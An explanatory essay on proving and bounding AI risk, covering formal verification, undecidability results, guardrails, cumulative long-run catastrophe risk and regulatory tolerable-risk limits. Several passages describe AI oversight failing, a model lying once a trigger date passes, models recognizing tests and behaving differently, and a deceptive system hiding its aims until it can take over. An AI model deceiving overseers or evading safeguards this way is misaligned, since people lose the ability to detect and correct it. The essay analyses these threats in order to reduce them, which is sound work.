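For the insulin pump, the world model would describe how food, exercise and insulin change a patient's blood sugar, and how inaccurate the sensor might be. The specification might require that blood sugar never fall below a certain level. The verifier would have to show that the pump's program meets this requirement for every patient and situation in the model. This guarantee is much more useful than a limit on each dose, but also much harder to prove.

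A developer could ask an AI model to write the pump's program and then verify the program without understanding how the model works. This avoids the very difficult task of proving properties of a large neural network.

The developer doesn't have to trust the model that writes the proof either, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that may have taken enormous effort to find. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues admitted that even fairly simple proofs about software took a lot of highly specialized work, and they hoped that AI would take over much of it. That hope now looks well founded, since by late 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of new results in research mathematics. A shortage of experts is therefore a much weaker objection to the proposal than it was.

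Making proofs easier to produce helps less with the other two components. A mathematician usually starts with an exact statement to prove, but "the pump will not harm the patient" is not exact. If an AI system also writes the specification, it may write one that is easy to prove but leaves out something important, and the checker will accept any valid proof of it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help here too, for example by finding cases that one possible specification allows and another forbids. Giving a patient 5 units ten times in an hour could meet a limit on each dose but exceed a limit on the day's total, and a doctor could easily say which limit was better.

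### How a proof moves the risk

Dalrymple and colleagues write that a verifier may be able to show that the probability of failure is zero "relative to the world model". The risk in the real world then depends on how often that model is wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that engineers have proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least:

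(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million and the system takes 1,000 steps, this probability is about 99.9%. Even with a proof of zero risk, the real risk could therefore be as high as about one in 1,000. It may be lower, since an error in the model does not always lead to harm. But the engineers need evidence for their value of ε, and showing that ε is extremely small is about as hard as showing by testing that failures are extremely rare.

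Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough by arguing that the model can include its own uncertainty. Nobody can predict people exactly, for instance, so the model can allow a range of behaviour, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of it. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain. If the model allows a patient to skip any meal, the verifier may reject every useful dose of insulin.

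They also argue that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing because a plan needs only one route that works, and the planner can correct mistakes on the way, while a proof of safety has to cover every route. The argument also has little to do with accidents, which can happen without anyone planning them.

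Their best answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators can then challenge the assumptions, and engineers can monitor whether they still hold. If a patient's blood sugar moved outside the range the model predicted, the pump could sound an alarm and switch to a simpler program. This is an advantage over an ordinary test, which may depend on assumptions nobody has noticed. But a monitor is another safeguard that can fail, so some risk remains.

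The machine running the program is also part of the world, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. Dung and Mai make the more general point that a system can satisfy the formal definition of safety and still cause a catastrophe if that definition is too narrow.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

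Some critics argue that nobody could prove an AI system safe even with a perfect specification. They usually rely on Henry Rice's 1953 theorem, which implies that no program can correctly answer, for every possible program, a question such as "Will this program ever do harm?"

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem roughly as follows. Suppose a perfect checker could read any AI system's code and answer "safe" or "unsafe". A programmer could then write a system that runs the checker on its own code, does harm if the answer is "safe", and behaves well if the answer is "unsafe". The checker would be wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

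However, a developer who wants one safe system does not need a perfect checker. Melo and colleagues point out that developers can start with parts they have proved safe and combine them in ways that preserve the proof. They can also refuse to run anything they can't prove safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The safe will stay closed forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November. A gatekeeper can't tell whether this program is safe, but it can refuse to run it. The Linux operating system already does this with some extensions to its core, admitting only those that its verifier can prove safe.

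Under this policy, the gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of tiny programs, the crude rule of rejecting any program that contained the forbidden command excluded 28% of the safe ones at the smallest size and 53% at the largest. More careful methods classified 98.2% of 483,641 short programs as safe or unsafe and made no errors. These figures may not carry over to large AI systems, but they suggest that the programs the theorem relies on are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose.

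Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes even the general conclusion, arguing that Rice's theorem does not always settle whether a check for a given trait is possible. But more computing power would not remove every limit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a limit on any sound verification system from the amount of information in the cases it has to judge.

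A check can also be possible in principle but impractical. Melo and colleagues note that if a model always stops and its inputs have a fixed size, a tester could try every input. But even a 40-character message, at eight bits per character, has about 10⁹⁶ possible versions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that a safety certificate for a fixed system may not hold after the system changes itself, and that no algorithm can determine in every case whether it will. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system keeps its certificate automatically only if it has stopped changing in ways that affect its behaviour. Developers could still block any change that lacks a new proof, but this would make the system less flexible,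 and companies that replace their models every few months would often need new proofs. These drawbacks matter because, as Dung and Mai point out, companies may not use a provably safe system if it performs worse than the alternatives.

### What Arvan claims to show

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that no evidence about a model can show that it is aligned with human values. He published the argument in the journal *AI & Society* and summarized it in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. In his example, a model might have learned the rule of telling people the truth, or the rule of telling them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lying. Everything researchers could have observed before that date fits both rules. The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one. Since there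 are infinitely many rules like the second, Arvan concludes that researchers can never reliably tell which rule a model has learned, and that misalignment is always much more likely than alignment.

Arvan is right that observations alone can't logically exclude the second kind of rule, but the same is true of everything people learn from experience. For example, all the bread anyone has ever eaten fits the rule that bread is nourishing until next Tuesday and poisonous afterwards.

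Arvan's conclusion about probability does not follow, because an infinite number of bad rules can have a small total probability. If their probabilities are 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, the total is 1%. He proposes controlling AI as societies control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But the only reason to expect these to work is that they have worked before, which is the kind of evidence he rejects.

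We have better reasons to worry about AI models than about bread, because models sometimes recognize tests and behave differently in them, and training may reward them for it. These are ordinary reasons for doubt, which better evidence could strengthen or weaken. Arvan's argument also does not affect a guarantee that holds whatever the model has learned. For example, a working limit on the insulin pump restricts each dose even if the AI system is planning to misbehave later.

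### What you don't have can't leak

Engineers can sometimes avoid a complicated safety proof by removing the hazard. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, developed this idea after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974. He titled a 1978 paper "What you don't have, can't leak". He wanted designers to keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, or use it under milder conditions, instead of adding equipment to control it. He also wanted simpler plants, which give people fewer chances to make mistakes. This approach became known as inherently safer design.

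In 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The gas was an intermediate, a chemical the plant made in order to produce the pesticide, and Kletz pointed out that storing it was convenient but not essential. A plant that used the chemical as fast as it made it could not have had a leak on that scale.

Inherently safer design is an awkward success for techno-solutionism. It is a technical remedy, but it often consists of using less technology.

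Removing one hazard may also introduce another. Early refrigerators used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people when they leaked. Around 1930, manufacturers began to replace them with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were much less toxic and did not burn. Refrigerators that used CFCs no longer carried the risk of poisoning from the older gases. But decades later, scientists discovered that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, a harm that nobody had anticipated.

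In AI, removing a hazard often means removing a connection or a permission. An agent on a computer with no network hardware can't break into a website from that computer. OpenAI took a more limited step when it removed the package store that its agents had used to reach the internet. Disconnecting an agent also prevents it from doing useful work online, and the risk can return if someone runs its code on a connected machine.

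### Simple limits around an AI system

If an AI system needs a dangerous ability to do its job, engineers can set limits, often called guardrails, on how it uses that ability. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), an announcement of a paper on the subject, suggests that the idea of guardrails may be too simple and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. One well-established method in that field is to put a small, thoroughly checked component around a complicated one that nobody can fully check, as in the insulin pump.

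Such a limit can cap the harm from an accident even when it can't prevent the accident. If a bank won't let a company's AI agent pay out more than $1,000 a day, the agent can't lose more than that in a day, however badly it behaves. The engineers don't have to understand the agent, but they do have to trust the bank's limit and make sure that every payment goes through the bank's check.

Limits work best on things that a simple program can measure, such as a dose, a speed or a sum of money. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that replaces any output rejected by a judging program with one the program accepts. The filtered system then always satisfies the judging program, but they concede that writing that program is the main difficulty. A simple limit won't work for a chatbot's advice, because deciding whether the advice is harmful may require detailed knowledge of the user's life.

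The system also needs something safe to do when it reaches the limit. A bank can refuse a payment and have someone review it in the morning, but a self-driving car can't switch off its controls on a motorway. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state.

They also suggest several narrow guarantees that would be useful well before anyone could prove a general AI system safe. One is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the proof and its assumptions are right, the chance of it making one of those pathogens is zero, but it could still make a dangerous one that nobody had put on the list.

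The same is true of the insulin pump. Suppose that, without any limits, a patient's yearly risk of serious harm is 10 in 10,000. Of this, 6 comes from single huge doses, 3 from too many ordinary doses and 1 from too little insulin. A working limit on each dose makes single huge doses impossible and cuts the total risk to 4 in 10,000. A limit on the daily total could remove much of the risk from too many ordinary doses, but it would sometimes withhold insulin that a patient needed. Engineers could prevent that by requiring a minimum dose, but the minimum could be an overdose for a patient who had not eaten.

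## Whether small risks add up to disaster over time

With a working limit on each dose, a patient using the insulin pump still faced a 4 in 10,000 risk of serious harm each year, or about 1.6% over 40 years. Patients may well accept this, partly because the exposure ends when they stop using the pump. Exposure to a technology that could destroy humanity may have no end date, so even a tiny yearly risk could eventually make disaster almost certain.

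The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use this reasoning against the hope that people can keep extremely powerful AI under control for thousands of years. By the destruction of humanity they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to run their own lives. They describe four ways to avoid it:

- **Technical plateau:** scientists never work out how to build AI that powerful.
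- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems exist, but destroying humanity would not serve their goals.
- **Oversight:** some powerful AI systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

The long-run argument is mainly about oversight, which depends most heavily on safeguards.

### Three obstacles to permanent oversight

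Most safeguards rely on a person or a device that can fail, a problem the paper calls bottlenecking. A company could require a human to approve whatever an AI system does with a weapon or a power station, but the human might miss the danger. An operator could have a switch to shut the system down, but the switch might not work. Regulations and lie detectors for AI models can also fail.

The perfection barrier is the extremely high standard that fallible technical safeguards would have to meet. Small risks accumulate over thousands of years. AI systems also grow more powerful over that time, so a safeguard that works on today's systems may not work on later ones.

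Cappelen and colleagues argue that even if better AI also helps people build better safeguards, as an optimist might expect, and safety is usually ahead, a new capability will sometimes arrive before anyone knows how to control it. They call this equilibrium fluctuation, and argue that enough of these dangerous periods could make disaster very likely. They also doubt that developers would ever stop at a safe level, because developers will keep making AI systems more powerful as long as the systems seem safe, and may give up a little control for a lot more power.

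Bottlenecking implies that every safeguard can fail, but the risk has a floor only if all the safeguards share a bottleneck. Cappelen and colleagues don't show that they must share one, although shared causes of failure are common enough to make this a reasonable worry.

### How a yearly risk accumulates

If the risk of disaster is p in every year, the chance of a disaster within n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

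| Yearly risk | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Making a constant yearly risk ten times smaller only means that the cumulative risk takes about ten times as long to reach the same level. Keeping the cumulative risk below 5% over 3,000 years would require a yearly risk below about one in 58,000.

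If the annual risk keeps falling, the total risk can level off well below 100%. Suppose the risk is 1% a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that. The cumulative chance of disaster is 9.6% after one decade and 16% after three, but it never gets much above 18%. If humanity survived the first century, its total risk from then on would be about one in 5,000.

The general condition involves the sum of the yearly risks. If p₁ is the risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second year if no disaster has happened yet, and so on, the chance of never having a disaster is:

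(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

When each risk is small, the chance of surviving them all is close to e raised to the power of minus their sum. So if no single year makes disaster certain, humanity has some chance of lasting forever exactly when the yearly risks have a finite sum. In the halving example, the decades contribute 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to 20%, so the chance of lasting forever is about e⁻⁰·², or 82%.

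The risk also has to fall fast enough. If it is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, it approaches zero, but the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit, so disaster is eventually certain. However, the cumulative risk is only about 8% after 3,000 years and takes around 10³⁰ years to reach 50%. Over the few thousand years that the paper covers, this risk is therefore less dangerous than the one that halves every decade, even though only the halving risk allows humanity to last forever.

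Lasting survival doesn't require zero risk. If engineers could always make the risk as low as they liked, they could limit it to 0.5% in the first century, 0.25% in the second, and keep halving it each century, and the total would never exceed 1%. But if the yearly risk can never fall below some fixed level above zero, disaster is eventually certain. The argument that small risks add up to disaster therefore depends on how strong the case is that such a minimum exists.

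Small risks can add up to a likely disaster even if safety returns after each dangerous period. Suppose a new capability brings a dangerous period every five years, each with a 2% risk of disaster, and the time in between is perfectly safe. Over 1,000 years, the chance of disaster is 98%. But if each period is 10% less dangerous than the one before, the total chance never rises above about 18%, however many periods there are.

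At least one industry, commercial aviation, has steadily reduced its risk. By Barnett's figures, a passenger's risk of being killed on a flight halved about every nine years between the 1970s and the early 2020s. Airlines learned much of what they know from crashes, but nobody could learn from a disaster that destroyed humanity. AI developers would have to learn enough from smaller accidents and near misses to prevent one.

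### When the years share a cause

The total risk may also be much lower if the same unknown fact determines the risk in every year. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a method of oversight is sound, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. The risk in the first year is 0.1%, as in the top row of the table. But the chance of disaster within 1,000 years is only 10% instead of 63%, because the method probably has no flaw.

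Each safe year is also slight evidence that the flaw doesn't exist. After a century without a disaster, the risk for the following year would be about 0.04%, even if nobody had improved anything.

Disaster is more likely when safeguards tend to fail together, but less likely over time when the risks in different years are correlated. Correlation between years concentrates the danger in fewer possible futures, and further disasters in the same future don't raise the chance of having at least one.

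Cappelen and colleagues allow for this when they write that small risks tend to accumulate if they are "not perfectly correlated". That is true, but how much the risks accumulate depends on how correlated they are. Cappelen and colleagues expect different AI systems to operate in different places under different kinds of oversight, which would make the risks more independent. If people replaced the method in the example every century, and each new method had its own 10% chance of the flaw, the risk over 1,000 years would be about 48%.

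### From four survival stories to one number

Cappelen and colleagues also estimate the total risk. They take the chance that each survival story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the four results, as one would for layers of safeguards. If each story has a 90% chance of success, the total risk is one in 10,000. If each has a 50% chance, the risk is 6.25%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is 66%. They think the 90% estimates are too optimistic and that a total risk of at least 5% is reasonable. Even if the two plateaus had a combined 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight would need a combined 75% chance of success in the remaining cases to keep the total risk down to 5%.

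Dung, who worked with Mai to compare the seven alignment techniques, objects that the list may be incomplete. For example, many powerful AI systems with different goals might stop each other from taking over, without people overseeing any of them. Leaving out a way to survive makes the estimated risk too high, so Dung treats the estimate as an upper bound. Dung suggests also using the more common method, which adds up the risks from particular ways AI could destroy humanity and gives a lower bound because it may miss some.

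In their December 2025 reply, Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle and were happy to add rival AI systems as a fifth story, but they doubted they had overestimated the risk by much. They compared their method to listing the reasons a friend might skip a party. An unlisted reason is possible, but a good list covers most of what is likely. Both sides' use of "upper bound" depends on the individual estimates being right. Someone who is too confident in alignment could still calculate too low a risk.

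*Defending Alignment* (Svarc, 2025) questions whether conflicting goals lead to destruction. Countries have conflicting long-term goals and pay for armies, but this alone does not show that they will destroy humanity. A father needs some power to look after his children, but that doesn't mean he always wants more. An AI system might likewise seek only limited power.

A failure of oversight may not be a disaster, which lowers the long-run risk. Suppose oversight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, but only one failure in 20 destroys humanity and people recover fully from the rest. The risk of humanity being destroyed within 1,000 years is then about 5%, compared with 63% if every failure destroyed humanity.

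Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because their power is roughly comparable, whereas people might have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI system. This is a fair distinction, but it doesn't provide the missing estimate of how often a failure would end in destruction. They also say that they never claimed alignment was extremely unlikely to succeed, and that countries do pose a serious risk of an extinction-level catastrophe over thousands of years. So the long-run argument is not really specific to AI, since any lasting danger with a constant risk would lead to the same result.

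### A thousand small decisions

Suppose governments and companies make 1,000 decisions to release slightly more capable AI systems, and each decision adds a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster. A regulator who considered each decision separately might approve them all, but together they would create a 9.5% risk of disaster.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle may fail when small risks add up over time. Roughly, the principle rules out policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. It may allow each decision on its own even when it would recommend caution about all of them together, and it doesn't specify which way a regulator should assess them. Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the short-term view, as they have with climate change.

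Vredenburgh also distinguishes decisive risks, such as nuclear war, from accumulative ones, such as a financial crisis. Before a crisis, banks may reduce their cash reserves for years without visible trouble because they can still borrow from each other. Then a shock that they could once have absorbed makes the banking system collapse. If AI weakened institutions in this way, the yearly risk would rise while the safety record still looked good. She recommends testing how well the whole system would cope with shocks, as central banks do.

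Cappelen and colleagues agree that accumulative risks are a political problem, but think an ideal version of the precautionary principle could handle them. It would account for how today's decisions affect later ones, since each year of development makes AI harder to give up. If the danger grows every year, it must eventually cross the permitted level, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

The second part of this reply works only when the yearly risk is rising. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would never cross a yearly limit of 0.2%, but would still add up to 63% over 1,000 years. A limit on the total risk over a longer period would catch it.

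### The climber and the chalk

The long-run argument implies that safeguards may not be good enough. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), two of whom also made the long-run argument, had already argued in *AI Safety* for the stronger claim that safeguards can make things worse. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk turns a few broken bones into a possible death, so refusing would be kinder.

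Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. **Certain failure:** a safety failure will happen. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people adopt safety measures than if they don't.
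4. **Common decency:** people should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people should not adopt safety measures. It is meant as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is highly implausible. Readers who reject the conclusion are asked to say which premise is wrong.

The argument is not meant to apply to safety measures in general. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more dangerous over time. On this view, AI is different because safety measures let developers build more powerful systems, which is a form of risk compensation.

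The comparison premise is plausible for a filter that lets a company release a stronger model. It is less plausible for safeguards that limit what AI can do, such as a bank's daily cap on an AI agent's payments, because the cap limits the day's losses to the same amount even if the model is more capable.

### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Optimists reject the first premise. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne say that safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, because a later disaster would involve a more powerful AI system. They doubt that safety can improve that fast, partly because safety, unlike damage, requires precision. They compare safety to darts, where hitting the inner tenth of a target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target at all.

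The darts comparison is too pessimistic for safeguards that fail independently, because adding just one that fails one time in ten cuts the risk tenfold. But the paper is right that a falling risk may not be enough if the stakes keep rising. Suppose the yearly risk halves every decade while the number of deaths in a disaster doubles. The expected number of deaths then stays the same every year, even though a disaster will probably never happen. The doubling would have to stop once a disaster would kill everyone, which would take about 200 years starting from 10,000 deaths, though the paper suggests that AI might do things worse than killing everyone.

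The reply they call mitigation is to accept that AI will fail and limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. This challenges the second premise. They don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug for a virus that an AI system is about to release. But they think the three obstacles also apply here, and that repairing damage can be harder than preventing it, much as cancelling a ripple in a pond takes very precise work even though anyone can make one by throwing a stone.

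They also warn that mitigation may make the time of the first failure less predictable. If damage equals the square of the number of years before a failure, a failure in year 10 causes 100 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same, but the expected damage is 125 units. Mitigation would still help in this example if it reduced the damage from any failure by more than a fifth. They concede something similar about handles fixed to the rock, which would make the climb easier but would also let the climber slow her fall, so giving her handles could be a good idea even if she fell from higher up.

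Holists say that the argument looks too narrowly at the first failure. The paper discusses three versions:

- **Learning from failure:** a more serious first failure may teach people more about preventing the next one. The authors answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse.
- **Net positive impact:** the benefits of powerful AI may outweigh even a final catastrophe. The authors call this a gamble, since AI could do enormous harm as well as enormous good.
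- **Point of no return:** if catastrophe is coming anyway, people might as well prevent the smaller accidents before it. The authors reply that nobody can be sure it is coming, and that making AI look safe might attract money and bring it sooner.

### Does the first fall end the climb?

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. The first is easier to accept than it may appear, because an accident that kills 10,000 people is far more likely than one that destroys humanity. But under the second premise, how the whole future goes depends on how powerful AI is when it first fails. That makes sense for the climber, because her fall ends the climb, but AI developers could have a serious accident, repair the fault and continue.

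In one of the paper's own examples, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack to succeed will kill 15 times as many people, but the total death toll will be 2,000 lower. The paper accepts that you should save the village and treats such cases as a challenge to the third premise, but the example undermines the second. Saving the village makes the first attack worse, which is consistent with the third premise, but it makes the overall result better.

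The argument therefore holds only if early accidents make later catastrophes less likely. If we count only deaths, even a very small reduction could be enough. An accident that killed 10,000 people would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of eight billion deaths by more than one in 800,000. But a safeguard that prevented the accident would also save lives on average if it lowered the chance of the later catastrophe, or raised it by less than one in 800,000. Nobody can estimate either effect nearly that precisely.

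*AI Survival Stories* suggests that an early accident could help prevent a later, worse one. In its example, a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned further development. Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", using an accident or near miss to win support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let every accident happen, since preventing one saves lives and may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

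The historical evidence for this is mixed. According to the paper, the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build. But the paper also notes that governments have not banned cars, which kill over a million people a year, or all sources of air pollution, which kills about seven million. None of its successful examples has lasted close to a thousand years.

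Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that accident leveraging would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fault they can fix, and a huge one might come too late. A deceptive AI system might also behave well until it was strong enough to take over, giving no warning. They would rather use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI, which they think could build a larger movement for a ban.

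Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no permanent ban that grew out of worker unrest over automation. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in England. New Jersey still bans self-service gasoline because of an old worry about automation, but angry workers in one country have little influence on AI policy in another.

Sterri and Skjelbred also think it may be wrong to allow serious harm for the sake of an uncertain future benefit. Vredenburgh similarly objects that regulators who deliberately leave safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be using the victims merely as a means. The authors reply that they support making use of accidents, not causing them or, in any morally relevant sense, allowing them. This answers the moral objection, but it also separates their proposal from the argument about the climber, because people can install every safeguard they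 have and still campaign for a ban after an accident.

The two papers are also in tension. According to the climber argument, an early fall is better because it does less damage, but *AI Survival Stories* says that a very small accident is unlikely to persuade humanity to stop. After the break-ins of 2026, the companies repaired their tests and paused some training, but continued to develop AI. If small accidents usually lead to repairs instead of bans, removing a safeguard to make one happen sooner would harm people without stopping AI development.

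## Deciding how much remaining risk to accept

If some risk will always remain, somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Older industries have done this for decades, and their definition of safety doesn't require zero risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write international standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is risk people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". ISO and IEC recommend the term "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because buyers might take "safety helmet" as a promise of safety.

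On this definition, a product can become unsafe without changing, because people come to expect more. A new car without seat belts was ordinary in 1955, but hardly anyone would call it safe now.

### The British limits

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, has put numbers on tolerable risk. The idea came from Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 he recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, so that the public and Parliament could debate them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, applies the approach to other industries:

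| One person's yearly risk of death | HSE's view |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in special cases |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The upper limit is ten times stricter for the public because other people impose the risk on them. HSE also says that a major industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. It took this limit from a political decision about one industrial area, Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

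HSE says the upper limits on risk are rarely the deciding factor, since most industries stay well below them. HSE can also act when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million each year, which is within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took action against landlords who were saving money by skipping safety checks, at their tenants' risk.

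### What a safeguard has to be worth

The rule for the middle region, "as low as reasonably practicable" or ALARP, goes back to a 1949 court case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The judges held that an owner may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE reads this as a deliberate bias towards safety, and doesn't accept a company's lack of money as an excuse.

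HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year. The explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. HSE's 2003 values range from about £1.3 million for a death to £300 for a slight injury.

1. At these values, the harm from one explosion comes to about £37.1 million.
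2. The chance of an explosion during the plant's life is 25 in 100,000, or 1 in 4,000.
3. Eliminating the risk is therefore worth £37.1 million ÷ 4,000, or about £9,300.
4. HSE thinks the company is unlikely to have to spend more than ten times the benefit, which makes the limit about £93,000.

Suppose a gas detector costs £50,000 and would prevent 90% of explosions, avoiding harm worth about £8,400. Its cost is only six times the benefit, so the company should normally install it. A second detector at the same price that stopped 90% of the remaining explosions would avoid harm worth about £840. It would cost 60 times its benefit, so the company could leave it out and accept the remaining risk of one explosion in a million years.

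The £93,000 limit on spending to protect 20 lives depends on the estimate that an explosion is very unlikely. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, the limit would be £9.3 million. HSE also doesn't accept such a calculation as an excuse for an intolerable risk or for ignoring established good practice.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators worked backwards from the accident rate they wanted. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of accidents, or roughly four in every 10 million flight hours. Regulators set a target of fewer than one in 10 million. A large airliner might have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so they allowed each condition a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight hours.

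The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current US guidance, accounts for common causes by treating multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. This matters because US rules also prohibit designs in which any single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe.

Even this target allows some accidents. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year will fly 90 million hours in 30 years. One failure condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of causing an accident in that time, and a hundred such conditions would cause about nine accidents.

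### Sweden's goal of zero

In 1997 Sweden's parliament decided that no number of road deaths was acceptable and adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Under this policy, road designers assume that drivers will make mistakes and try to keep the force of any crash low enough to survive. They put steel cables between opposing lanes, for example, and favour speed limits of 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians.

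Swedish roads have become much safer, but deaths are still far from zero. In 1997, 541 people died. The first target was fewer than 270 deaths by 2007, but 471 people died that year. Deaths fell to 221 in 2019 and 204 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic, then stayed above 200 for the next four years.

Sweden's goal of zero road deaths may explain only a little of its 59% drop in deaths. Great Britain had no such national goal, and its road deaths still fell by 51%, from 3,599 in 1997 to 1,752 in 2019. The evidence for particular measures is better. On roads where Swedish engineers installed cable barriers, deaths fell by roughly three-quarters.

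Vision Zero differs from techno-solutionism because it sets a goal without predicting that anyone will reach it. It also involves sacrifices, since lower speed limits make journeys slower. Its advantage over ALARP is that nobody can declare the work finished. But road planners have limited budgets, so they still have to compare costs and lives saved when they choose what to do next.

### What the EU asks of AI developers

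Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Developers must reduce risk until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, is "acceptable", though the Act sets no numerical threshold for this. They should first design risks out as far as is technically feasible, then add controls, then give users information and training. ISO and IEC recommend the same order.

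Article 9 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

General-purpose models come under different rules, which the EU explains in a voluntary code of practice from 2025. Developers who sign the code agree to choose their own acceptance criteria in advance for each large-scale risk, such as loss of control over a model, and to write them down. The criteria usually define levels of capability and the safeguards each level needs, with a safety margin for error. Developers must not go ahead with a model until it meets the criteria.

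No leading AI developer appears to have published a maximum probability of catastrophe, per year or per model. The closest may be xAI's 2025 risk framework, which requires its models to answer fewer than one in 20 requests that they should refuse. Like the gas detector's 10%, this is a limit on how often one safeguard fails, and it does not show how likely a catastrophe is. Google and Anthropic use words such as "acceptable" and "low" instead of a number.

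Companies have a reasonable excuse for not publishing a limit. A company that can't measure a risk of one in a million gains little by promising to stay below it, and METR's reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect even a higher risk. But a published limit would still be useful, because outsiders could argue about whether it was strict enough, as Layfield wanted them to do with nuclear power.

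### When the accident could kill everyone

Cost-benefit rules work best when the harm is limited and somebody can estimate its probability. At HSE's 2003 value for a death, the loss of eight billion lives comes to about £10.7 quadrillion. A safeguard that removed a one-in-a-million chance of this loss would be worth £10.7 billion, and one that removed a one-in-1,000 chance would be worth £10.7 trillion. For advanced AI, experts' probability estimates differ by more than this factor of 1,000, so the result depends mostly on which estimate someone uses.

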